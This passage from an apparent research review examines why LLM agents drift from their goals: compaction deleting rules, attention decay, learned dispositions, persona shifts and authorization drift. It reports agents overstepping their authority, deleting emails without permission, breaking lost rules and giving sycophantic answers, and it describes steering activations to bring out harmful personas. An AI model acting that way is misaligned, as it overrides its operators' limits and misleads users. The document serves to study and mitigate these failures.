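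### From a missing rule to a broken one

Chen's main experiment measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. The agent had to respond with a single tool call, which a program checked for the prohibited effect. Five of the nine tasks used rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit of $100. The other four used safety norms that models often follow unprompted, such as not destroying a production database. Seven models each completed 27 runs per condition.

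No model broke a rule that was still in its full context. After one compaction, the average violation rate was 30 per cent, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never stated the rule, the rate was 47 per cent. Compaction therefore made the agents behave more like agents that had never received the rule, as this view predicts. Violations of the organisation-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points and violations of the safety norms by only 6, presumably because the models had already learned the norms in training.

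Three other models then judged whether 81 of the compacted contexts still contained the rule. None of the 18 agents whose context kept the rule broke it, compared with 40 per cent of the other 63. Chen also edited GLM-5.1's summary. The agent broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored it or when the agent had the full history of about 5,900 tokens. This is strong evidence that deleting the rule caused the violations, although it comes from one model and a short history.

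The model that writes the summary and the agent that acts on it both affect how often rules are broken, although Chen attributes the failures only to the model that writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with DeepSeek's. With the same DeepSeek summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 33 per cent of runs and DeepSeek in 93 per cent.

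Chen required very short summaries, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for deployed agents. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. The final request also explicitly asked for the prohibited action, so an agent that complied was still doing what a user wanted.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) tested agents that nobody had asked to break a rule. The simulated tasks covered 16 kinds of office and technical work, and agents could always finish by permitted means. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary omitted the agent's limits, and whether a tool for exceeding them was available. With the limits missing and the tool available, agents exceeded their authority in 55 per cent of runs, and in 62 per cent across ten further kinds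 of work. Restoring the limits reduced the rate to zero, even with the tool still available. In a separate comparison, the violation rate was zero after compaction that preserved the limits and 87 per cent after compaction that omitted them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these figures show the effect of omitting them, not how often summaries do so.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens and compacted the histories with several methods. On average, only 17 per cent of the constraints survived. The researchers had stitched many of these histories together from separate conversations, which could make an old constraint look as if it no longer applied. But in research runs that they had not stitched together, only about 5 per cent survived.

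They also tested the consequences in an experiment modelled on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox. In the experiment, an agent had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The requirement to wait for permission survived in 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails without permission in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where the requirement was lost (37 per cent).

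Larger models lose rules as well. Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models on two programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what not to change about six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build. Compacting earlier and more often hardly changed the task scores of the two models with the largest context limits, which could reread their files. An operator who checks only whether the work gets done would therefore not notice that rules were missing.

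In these experiments, the agent's working record usually kept the goal but lost a limit on how to pursue it. Summaries are meant to let the agent continue the task, so they rarely omit it. Compaction therefore explains why an agent oversteps its limits better than it explains why one spends its session on the checkout.

### Commitment drift and binding drift

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose track of a goal. In commitment drift, the intention is absent from later contexts, as it would be if the shop agent's summary stopped mentioning invoices. In binding drift, the goal and its object are both present, but the agent no longer connects them. This would happen if the shop's agent still meant to fix the invoice function but edited a similar rounding function in the checkout code.

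Arjmandi built an agent with a separate repair for each problem and tested it on interactive puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Language models propose goals, hypotheses and actions, while ordinary code keeps the records and decides what to accept. The commitment repair stores a plan outside the model, and the component that takes actions consults it. The binding repair shows every active goal next to the objects it concerns, in the same place in the prompt each turn. Each repair has a setting that turns it on or off without changing the rest of the agent.

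An agent without a stored plan has nothing to deviate from, so its drift would be undefined. Arjmandi's program therefore works out the plan the complete system would have stored, keeps it hidden from the agent, and compares each action with it. An action that applies the plan's method to the wrong object is a binding error, and one that ignores both the method and the target counts as abandonment. Arjmandi tested all four combinations of the two repairs on one game, running the combination with both repairs off four times and the others three times each.

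| Commitment repair | Binding repair | Abandonment | Binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 | 0 |
| Off | On | 1.00 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Undefined | Undefined |

Turning off the commitment repair raised abandonment from zero to its maximum in the two of three runs where the program could calculate it. Turning off the binding repair changed nothing in this game or a second one. Arjmandi attributes this to the program code, which already checks which object each action hits, so binding errors could not appear. With both repairs off, the agent never formed the hypotheses that the program uses to build a plan.

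The maximum score is less striking because, with the commitment repair off, the program scored the agent against a plan the agent had never seen, which any agent would struggle to follow. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs across the whole project, so the experiment can't show that keeping to the plan was useful. It supports half of the distinction, since abandonment changed without any change in binding errors. Nobody has yet shown binding errors changing without a change in abandonment in this system.

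The distinction is still useful for diagnosis, because searching the context for the goal would reveal commitment drift but miss binding drift. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) sets a similar standard for rules, which must be "present, sound, and correctly bound" when the agent makes a decision. A rule that survives in a weakened form is present but not sound. For example, if a summary shortened the shop agent's rule to "take care when sending invoices", the rule would still mention invoices but would no longer forbid anything.

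### Attention decay, an older explanation

Before compaction became common, researchers had a different explanation for why an agent might stop following an instruction that was still in its context. A model's attention weights over earlier tokens add up to one, so each new message can reduce the system prompt's share. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this shrinking share attention decay and proposed that it causes chatbots to stop following their prompts.

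In one experiment, two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the message it had received with a test question, and a short program scored the answer. Over 200 conversations, the copies drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. In a smaller model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply and fell sharply between turns.

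Li and colleagues acknowledged that this showed only that the two declines happen together. They then directly increased the share of attention given to the system prompt, replacing a share of $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. The chatbots followed their prompts better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. This doesn't establish that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention might strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it. The chatbots also began to follow each other's instructions, which imitation explains better than forgetting does.

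Later work tested this account in several ways. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) found that GPT-4o failed to follow earlier instructions even though it could still reproduce them accurately.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents eight formatting rules and then had them investigate a software fault over up to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of runs at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but included a required incident number in every response. The paper's title is too general, because the same model obeyed three of the five prohibitions in at least 87 per cent of runs at every turn measured, and Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing phrase from the start.

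To separate the effect of the context's length from that of its content, Gamage added either descriptions of cloud-computing tools or neutral descriptions of similar length. The cloud descriptions made rule-breaking more common. The neutral ones accounted for 38 per cent of that increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, the only two models tested with them. Gamage still considers attention the main cause but concedes that copying could contribute. A model can imitate its earlier responses that include the incident number, but a response without bullet points gives it no comparable example to follow, and one with them sets a bad example.

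In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models from the Pythia and Qwen families pairs of different prompts, each followed by the same text, and compared the models' activations, the numbers inside a model while it processes text. After $t$ tokens of shared text, the difference between the activations was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the shared text becomes ten times as long. Strengthening attention to the prompt made the models follow instructions better, but they also began to echo the instructions in their output.

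So the direct influence of a prompt does fade. But the shared text was written independently of either prompt, whereas an agent's history depends on its prompt. After a few hours of work on invoices, the shop's agent has file names, test results and notes about invoices throughout its context, and these can sustain the goal even if the original thirty words have little influence.

Arike and colleagues found that distance in tokens alone produced little drift, which is also hard to explain by attention decay. But their filler was a single repeated token, which may be unusually easy for a model to ignore. Gamage varied the neutral descriptions to avoid this problem, and length still explained less than half of the effect. The content of the intervening text seems to matter more than its length. Deletion can't explain the drift in the trading simulation either, because the system prompt stayed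 in the agents' context throughout.

### When a step towards the goal takes its place

An agent can also neglect a goal that is still in its context because one step toward that goal takes over. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In its example, an agent has to identify an actress and then look up something else about her. The first search identifies her, but the agent runs three more searches about the same film. Each search looks reasonable by itself. The first view could also explain the extra searches, since the agent may simply be repeating its earlier actions.

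In a system of several agents, one agent's whole job may be a subgoal. Shen and colleagues describe a group in which some agents search for an answer and another verifies it. The verifier repeatedly rejects answers that already meet the task's requirements, because its role is to admit only answers beyond doubt. The searchers keep revising, and a run that had already produced an acceptable answer can end in failure. If the program gives the verifier only its role and the proposed answers, the verifier never had the overall goal in its context, so it can't have forgotten it. To fix this, an engineer would have to change what the program passes between the agents.

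Shen and colleagues instead added a supervising model that sees the overall goal and the work so far. At each step, it makes a yes-or-no judgement that takes little compute about whether to intervene, and it reasons about what to tell the agent only if the answer is yes. The supervisor raised single-agent scores on seven question-answering tests by 1.84 points without special training and by 6.66 points after reinforcement learning, when it intervened less than once per task. In a system of five agents, an untrained supervisor lowered performance, while a trained one raised it by 5.34 points. Some of these gains in correct answers could come from having a second model reason about the problem, without any drift being corrected.

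### What restating the goal repairs

Restoring a deleted instruction works well. Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the rules outside the summary and inserts them word for word after each compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. It also didn't make agents refuse too much. In a test with three models, they completed 99 per cent of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was left in the full history.

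Pinning rules requires identifying them first. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any constraint to a separate list. The list captured over 90 per cent of the constraints. Adding the list to the summary raised compliance on test questions with two possible answers from about 54 per cent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 per cent.

Saving an agent's full history seems to help less than a short reminder the agent can't overlook. Salle and colleagues had the program save the history to a file and tell the agent where to find it. No model's task scores clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measure task performance, not obedience to rules, so the evidence is indirect.

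The first view seems to support the opposite approach, since clearing the agent's history reduced copying. The program can reconcile the two by discarding old actions, which the agent might imitate, and keeping the instructions, which can't be recovered from anywhere else. The trading experiment that emptied the agent's context did much the same, because it kept the system prompt.

Restating an instruction has limits even when the instruction really was lost. Chen notes that pinning works only for rules that someone can extract and quote, which excludes expectations the operator never stated. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox constraint right after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell only from 30 to 13. The agent was still working from the same summary, which in their published example had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete emails.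 Reinserting a constraint without correcting such a summary gives the agent two conflicting descriptions of its job.

Restating the goal also helps little when an agent already knows it but struggles to act on it. Menon and colleagues often saw this in thinking models that had taken over a drifting run.

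## Third view: the model's own dispositions change or take over

The third view is that drift comes from the model's weights, whereas copying and forgetting occur in the agent's context. A general disposition, such as protecting private data or agreeing with the user, may gradually override the operator's instruction during a run, even though the disposition itself stays the same. Or the developer may retrain the model between runs, after which the same prompt produces different behaviour.

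This view predicts that agents will drift readily towards their learned dispositions and rarely away from them. If drift came only from copying or forgetting, swapping the assigned goal with the competing one should make little difference.

### Do agents drift towards what they learned to value?

Saebo and colleagues built their coding experiments around this comparison. For each of three pairs of conflicting values, they tested a constraint that favoured one value and a constraint that favoured the other. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each completed ten runs of twelve requests per condition. The table covers the runs with hostile comments in the code.

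| The constraint favoured | It required the agent to | What happened when comments argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility over privacy | Send raw user records | GPT-5 mini broke it almost every time; Haiku 4.5 also drifted significantly |
| Privacy over utility | Anonymise all records | Only Grok Code Fast 1 clearly drifted |
| Convenience over security | Write test passwords into the code | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke it increasingly often |
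| Security over convenience | Keep passwords out of the code | Little drift |
| Efficiency over security | Rely on an earlier login check | GPT-5 mini broke it in every run by the ninth request; the others rarely did |
| Security over efficiency | Repeat the login check for sensitive operations | Little drift |

GPT-5 mini drifted towards privacy or security in all three pairs and Haiku 4.5 in two, and neither drifted much the other way. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy in response to comments that other teams needed the full data, and it openly told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok's safety training may have been weaker.

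The scoring method favours the hypothesis in one of the three pairs. A program searched the agents' code for fixed patterns, and under the convenience constraint it recorded a violation whenever the required passwords were missing. An agent that forgot them was therefore scored the same as one that had drifted towards security. The efficiency constraint avoids this problem, because to violate it GPT-5 mini had to write a login check that its prompt explicitly prohibited. A second model, used to check only for openly planned violations, found none at the start but some in every run by the ninth request. This is the paper's most convincing result, although it comes from GPT-5 mini alone.

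It is less clear that learned values explain the pattern. Saebo and colleagues did not measure each model's values independently. They inferred them from the difference between the two directions of drift, which makes the explanation partly circular. Grok's behaviour would fit it too if one assumed that Grok has different values. Some comments may also have been more persuasive than others. One was a warning that external auditors had found a critical privacy breach and that large fines might follow, while another was a colleague's tip about saving 150 milliseconds. An agent that did not especially value privacy might still be more likely to change course after the warning. The researchers acknowledge that their causal analysis was limited.

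Learned values also did little by themselves, since most agents seldom broke their constraints when no comments argued against them.

The simulations described earlier give this view mixed support. The trading agents drifted further from the goal of profit than from the goal of low emissions, as they would if training had favoured environmental concern. But the goal of putting insured patients first should conflict with learned values much more sharply, and most of the newer models kept to it in the emergency room simulation.

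A learned association can also lead an agent to take a detour that nothing in its input justifies. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. One version of the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of the agent's non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the agent reached the goal square in almost 99 per cent of runs, so the key distracted it without replacing its goal.

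### A trait as a direction in the activations

All these experiments infer a disposition from behaviour, but researchers can also look for one in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. In GPT-OSS-20B, each list has 2,880 numbers. A list defines a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the difference between two points defines a direction. A model represents a trait as a direction if its activations lie further along that direction when its output shows more of the trait.

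Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic's research on the character of its models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used the same basic procedure. For each trait, such as sycophancy, they wrote instructions that bring it out and instructions that suppress it. The model answered 20 questions under five phrasings of the instruction. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that scored too low. They then averaged the activations at one layer over the remaining answers and subtracted:

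$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the average activation with the trait, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ is the average without it, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the persona vector. Subtraction removes much of what the two sets of answers share, such as topics and grammar.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, with an average of (2, 5, 1) in sycophantic answers and (2, 1, 4) in candid ones. Subtracting the candid average from the sycophantic one gives the persona vector, (0, 4, −3), which has length 5. To measure a new answer, a researcher projects its activation onto the vector by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products and dividing by the vector's length. An activation of (3, 4, 1) gives (0 + 16 − 3) / 5 = 2.6. The sycophantic average gives 3.4 and the candid one −1.6, so the new answer is closer to the sycophantic average.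 Repeating the measurement at every turn shows whether the model's activations move along this direction during a conversation.

Researchers test whether a direction causes a trait or only accompanies it by steering, which is adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. According to the review *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding a harmful persona direction made models misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour.

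Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through 17 saved stages of the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Directions usable for steering these traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and they still steered the finished model. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced how strongly steering brought out the evil and sycophantic traits but did not remove the directions. If this holds for larger models, training for good behaviour weakens some dispositions, but later context or training can still bring them out.

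Equal movements along two persona vectors can still produce unequal changes in behaviour. *PERSONA* (2026) found that stronger steering generally increased a trait proportionally, but traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, hardly responded even to strong steering. Traits that a model already showed fully had little room to increase. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from an audit of open models, but did not settle whether its map of traits would still hold after further training.

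### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model's whole character. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Each model answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, under five prompts per role. It also answered these questions in its ordinary Assistant character. The researchers subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average for the ordinary Assistant, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

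The axis closely matched the main way the roles differed. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were at the Assistant end, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. When the researchers steered models away from the Assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. Before steering, Qwen still called itself Qwen when it played a debugger. After steering, it called itself "Alex Carter" and claimed a decade of experience.

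To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and projected the average activation at each turn onto the axis. The projections stayed within the Assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. This drift occurred in all three models tested, whichever of three models played the user, and without any attempt to break the tested model's restrictions.

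The movement was somewhat related to behaviour. In a separate test, the researchers gave models a role, asked a harmless question and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

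The researchers then tried to stop the movement with activation capping. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}$ the axis scaled to length one, and $\tau$ a chosen minimum, the program changes the activation at each token as follows:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\min(\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 units along the axis to bring the projection up to 2. It leaves an activation unchanged if its projection is already above 2. Capping at several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that impose a harmful persona, with no loss on tests of ability. The researchers also replayed a conversation in which Qwen had come to endorse a user's delusions about AI consciousness. With capping, Qwen gave measured answers instead. The position on the axis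 therefore appears to help cause the behaviour.

These findings apply to agents only indirectly. Lu and colleagues tested chatbots without reasoning training, none of them a frontier model, and most agents don't work on the subjects that caused drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) looked at much longer coding sessions, including one of 9,643 agent steps, and tested models at different points in them. It found substantial drift in some models, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Fifteen turns about code may be too few to reveal this drift, or a change of tone may not show up as movement along the axis.

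### Changed disposition or changed input?

None of this shows that a model's disposition changed during a conversation. The weights were the same at turn 15 as at turn 1. A person can be patient with friends and short with salesmen without any change in temperament. Similarly, a model's activations and behaviour can change because its input has changed, while its rule for responding to input stays fixed.

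Lu and colleagues' own analysis supports this objection. They converted each user message into a numerical summary of its meaning and used it to predict where the model's next answer would fall on the axis. The latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in that position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just written. Earlier turns could still matter indirectly by influencing what the user wrote next.

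One of their transcripts shows that the movement can be reversed. A user told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and its activations moved far from the Assistant end. They returned after a series of ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

In the coding sessions of *ContextEcho*, inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the intended tone in all 23 models tested. Compacting the context did not reliably restore it, possibly because a summary can preserve the tone of the text it replaces.

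*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) applies to this problem the principle from human testing that observed behaviour is evidence of an underlying disposition, not the disposition itself. A wrong answer may come from ignorance, a misreading or an excessive tendency to help, and only testing under varied conditions can separate these causes. For an agent that has drifted, the obvious test is to restart it with its original input, without the accumulated history or stored memories. If its weights have not changed, its behaviour must return to what it was, apart from random variation. Within a single run, therefore, the third view can claim only that a fixed disposition takes over as the context changes.

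That narrower claim is compatible with copying. The context can move the activations towards a trait, and the model's next output then adds more text that expresses the trait. Persona drift researchers have also proposed why this movement might favour some traits over others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the Assistant as an underspecified character that the model fills in from many different examples. It argues that, without a human partner, this character settles into whatever training reinforced most. An agent that works alone for hundreds of steps also has no human partner, but the paper only proposes this explanation and does not test it on agents.

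### Nobody has isolated the assigned goal

A trait is how a model behaves across many tasks, while a goal is what it is trying to achieve in a particular one, so an agent's goal can drift while its traits stay the same. If the shop's agent abandons the invoices and starts improving the checkout, it is still a polite, competent coding assistant and could stay at the Assistant end of the axis throughout. A sycophancy vector might show that the sales manager's complaint had affected the agent, but not whether the agent was still trying to fix the invoices.

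Arghal and colleagues came closer by looking for goal-related information in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated the grids. They used linear probes, which *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes as simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a frozen model's activations. The probes were trained to identify whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

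On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39 per cent of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified almost 76 per cent. The model therefore seems to encode much of this information in a form that no single direction captures, and the subtraction method described above would probably miss it. The small network also placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position, even on the largest grids.

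The decoded map also helped to explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. In those cases, the agent may have been pursuing the right goal with a poor idea of where things were, which its behaviour alone could not reveal. Other probes predicted the agent's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, but they predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only about 7 per cent of cases.

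But an agent can know where the goal square is without aiming to reach it, since an agent ordered to avoid the square would need the same information. The researchers also replaced activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent had moved. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. They therefore could not identify a single place in the network that holds the goal and controls the action.

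Arghal and colleagues write that no established method reliably attributes goals to agents. Their study did not measure drift, and the persona studies measured traits and roles. As of these studies, nobody has isolated an agent's assigned goal in its activations, separately from a trait or persona, and then shown that goal weakening or being replaced by another during a run. A later section covers activation tests for injected instructions, which address a different question.

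### When training changes more than it should

The objection about fixed weights no longer applies once a developer trains the model further. When researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, it may start to misbehave in unrelated situations, a result known as emergent misalignment.

*Where is the Mind?* explains this with persona vectors. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the training error most quickly, and moving the model along an existing persona direction does this faster than teaching it one narrow behaviour. The change of persona then affects almost everything the model does. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that their vectors predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning and could be used to control them. This evidence links an internal measurement to lasting changes in behaviour more closely than any study of drift within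 a run. A company could cause such a shift by accident if its training data contained enough bad conduct.

Measuring the shift takes some care, because training changes both the model's weights and the text it produces. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the two. Let $a(M, T)$ be the average projection when model $M$ reads text $T$, with 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it. The total shift is then

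$$a(M_1,T_1)-a(M_0,T_0) = \big[a(M_0,T_1)-a(M_0,T_0)\big] + \big[a(M_1,T_1)-a(M_0,T_1)\big].$$

In the first bracket, the original model reads the old and new answers, so the bracket captures only the change in the text. In the second, both models read the same new answers, so it captures only the change in the weights.

In that paper, several models fine-tuned on human data wrote answers that lay about half a standard deviation further from the Assistant end of the axis when the original model processed them. Answers from a model trained with reference answers showed almost no shift on this measure (−0.06 standard deviations), but the shift was −0.63 when the trained model processed the text. Its internal state had apparently moved while its answers stayed much the same by the first measure, which is the reverse of the objection discussed above. However, the researchers had built the axis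 for the original model, and it may not have meant quite the same thing in the trained one.

The names of trait directions should also be treated with caution. In the same study, the direction labelled "sycophantic" barely distinguished answers that pushed back against the user from answers that didn't, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agents that learn from their own experience add a feedback loop. If an agent learns only by writing notes to its stored memory, its weights stay fixed, and deleting the notes undoes the change. But if its developer trains the weights on its past runs, the agent's choices become its training data. Suppose the shop's staff thank the agent whenever it works on the checkout, and the developer treats their thanks as a reward. Training would then strengthen a preference for checkout work, and the agent would carry that preference into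 new sessions, even with an empty context. This is a prediction from how such training works, but OpenAI saw a related problem in a deployed product where users' ratings were one of the rewards.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the model had moved away from what its developer intended without an attacker being involved.

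OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward agreement for its own sake. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

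OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But users' approval is a poor check on a model that has become too eager to please them, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

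By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. If the prompt change worked as well as OpenAI says, an instruction can partly offset a disposition in the weights, though the company still considered it necessary to replace them.

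The case is good evidence that an ordinary update can shift a model's dispositions, but weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the shift. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company published no experiment that removed them one at a time. OpenAI also reported that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

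The rollback involved a chatbot, and the problem could appear without any single conversation drifting. But an agent built on such a model could start giving more weight to the sales manager's complaint on the day of the update, even though its prompt, memory and tools had not changed.

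## Fourth view: most reported drift is not a change of goal

The first three views explain how an agent loses or replaces its goal. A sceptic would say that most agents labelled "drifting" have done neither. On this view, some still pursue the assigned goal but overstep their limits or misread an unclear instruction, and others behave so erratically that no goal explains their behaviour.

Several of the results above fit this view. Qwen3-235B named profit as its sole objective while it held on to the wrong stocks. Compaction usually deleted limits but kept the task. In the trading simulation, a more explicit system prompt removed most of the drift under pressure, perhaps because the shorter prompt was unclear to some agents.

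If the sceptic is right, an agent's deviations should either help with the assigned task or vary from run to run. They should seldom consistently serve another goal at the task's expense.

### Overstepping limits to get the job done

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that offered both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. They define authorization drift as an agent expanding its own authority while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker or outside instruction directing it to do so. An agent's authority covers the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and the period in which it may act. A run counts as drift if even one action falls outside these limits.

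The researchers started with 746 skills (instruction files for particular jobs) from a public collection for the OpenClaw agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned skills into task plans, each with a short permitted route and at least five opportunities to overstep. The researchers' pipeline generated simulated tools from each plan, and two other models each attempted every task four times. A task passed if at least one of the eight runs made all the required tool calls and at least two runs overstepped. A revising model rewrote the tasks that failed, for up to three rounds. Almost half of all tasks eventually went to human reviewers.

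In one task, the user wants a poll to schedule a planning meeting. The agent should close the poll once four people have voted and report the winning time, which takes three kinds of tool call. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this but also sent calendar invitations and saved a summary. It listed both in its final response and offered to post to Slack. In drifting runs across ten models, agents often looked at the voters' profiles or sent an unrequested invitation, but they never rescheduled a reminder, which offered no immediate benefit. The agents took the extra steps that looked useful, as the sceptic would expect.

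However, the benchmark's design encourages this result. The permitted tools returned hints, such as a field recommending a calendar invitation. Cao and colleagues write that the hints exert no external pressure, but the revising model could strengthen a weak hint by adding a suggested action. It was also instructed to soften prohibitions in tasks with unstated limits, and to add some vagueness where the request gave agents no reason to look for more. In the poll task, agents are asked for a follow-up that suits the team's "usual communication style", which could reasonably be read to include a calendar invitation. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. It also gives agents no rival goal, so it can't show whether overstepping is more common than a change of goal.

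The drift rate ranged from 3 per cent of runs for Llama 4 Maverick to 61 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57 per cent. The Qwen model helped select the tasks, which may have inflated its rate. Models that completed more tasks also drifted more, with a correlation of 0.86, partly because a model that does little can't overstep. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27 per cent of its runs. When Cao and colleagues allowed for model family and type of work, successful runs were not clearly more likely to include drift than failed ones.

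The tasks seldom forced agents to overstep. In 86 per cent of them, at least one run across eight models succeeded without drift, although a human auditor found a fully sound permitted route in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks. Making agents plan before acting cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate from 61 to 8 per cent, but its success rate in runs without drift fell from 94 to 23 per cent, so it mostly avoided overstepping by failing to do the work.

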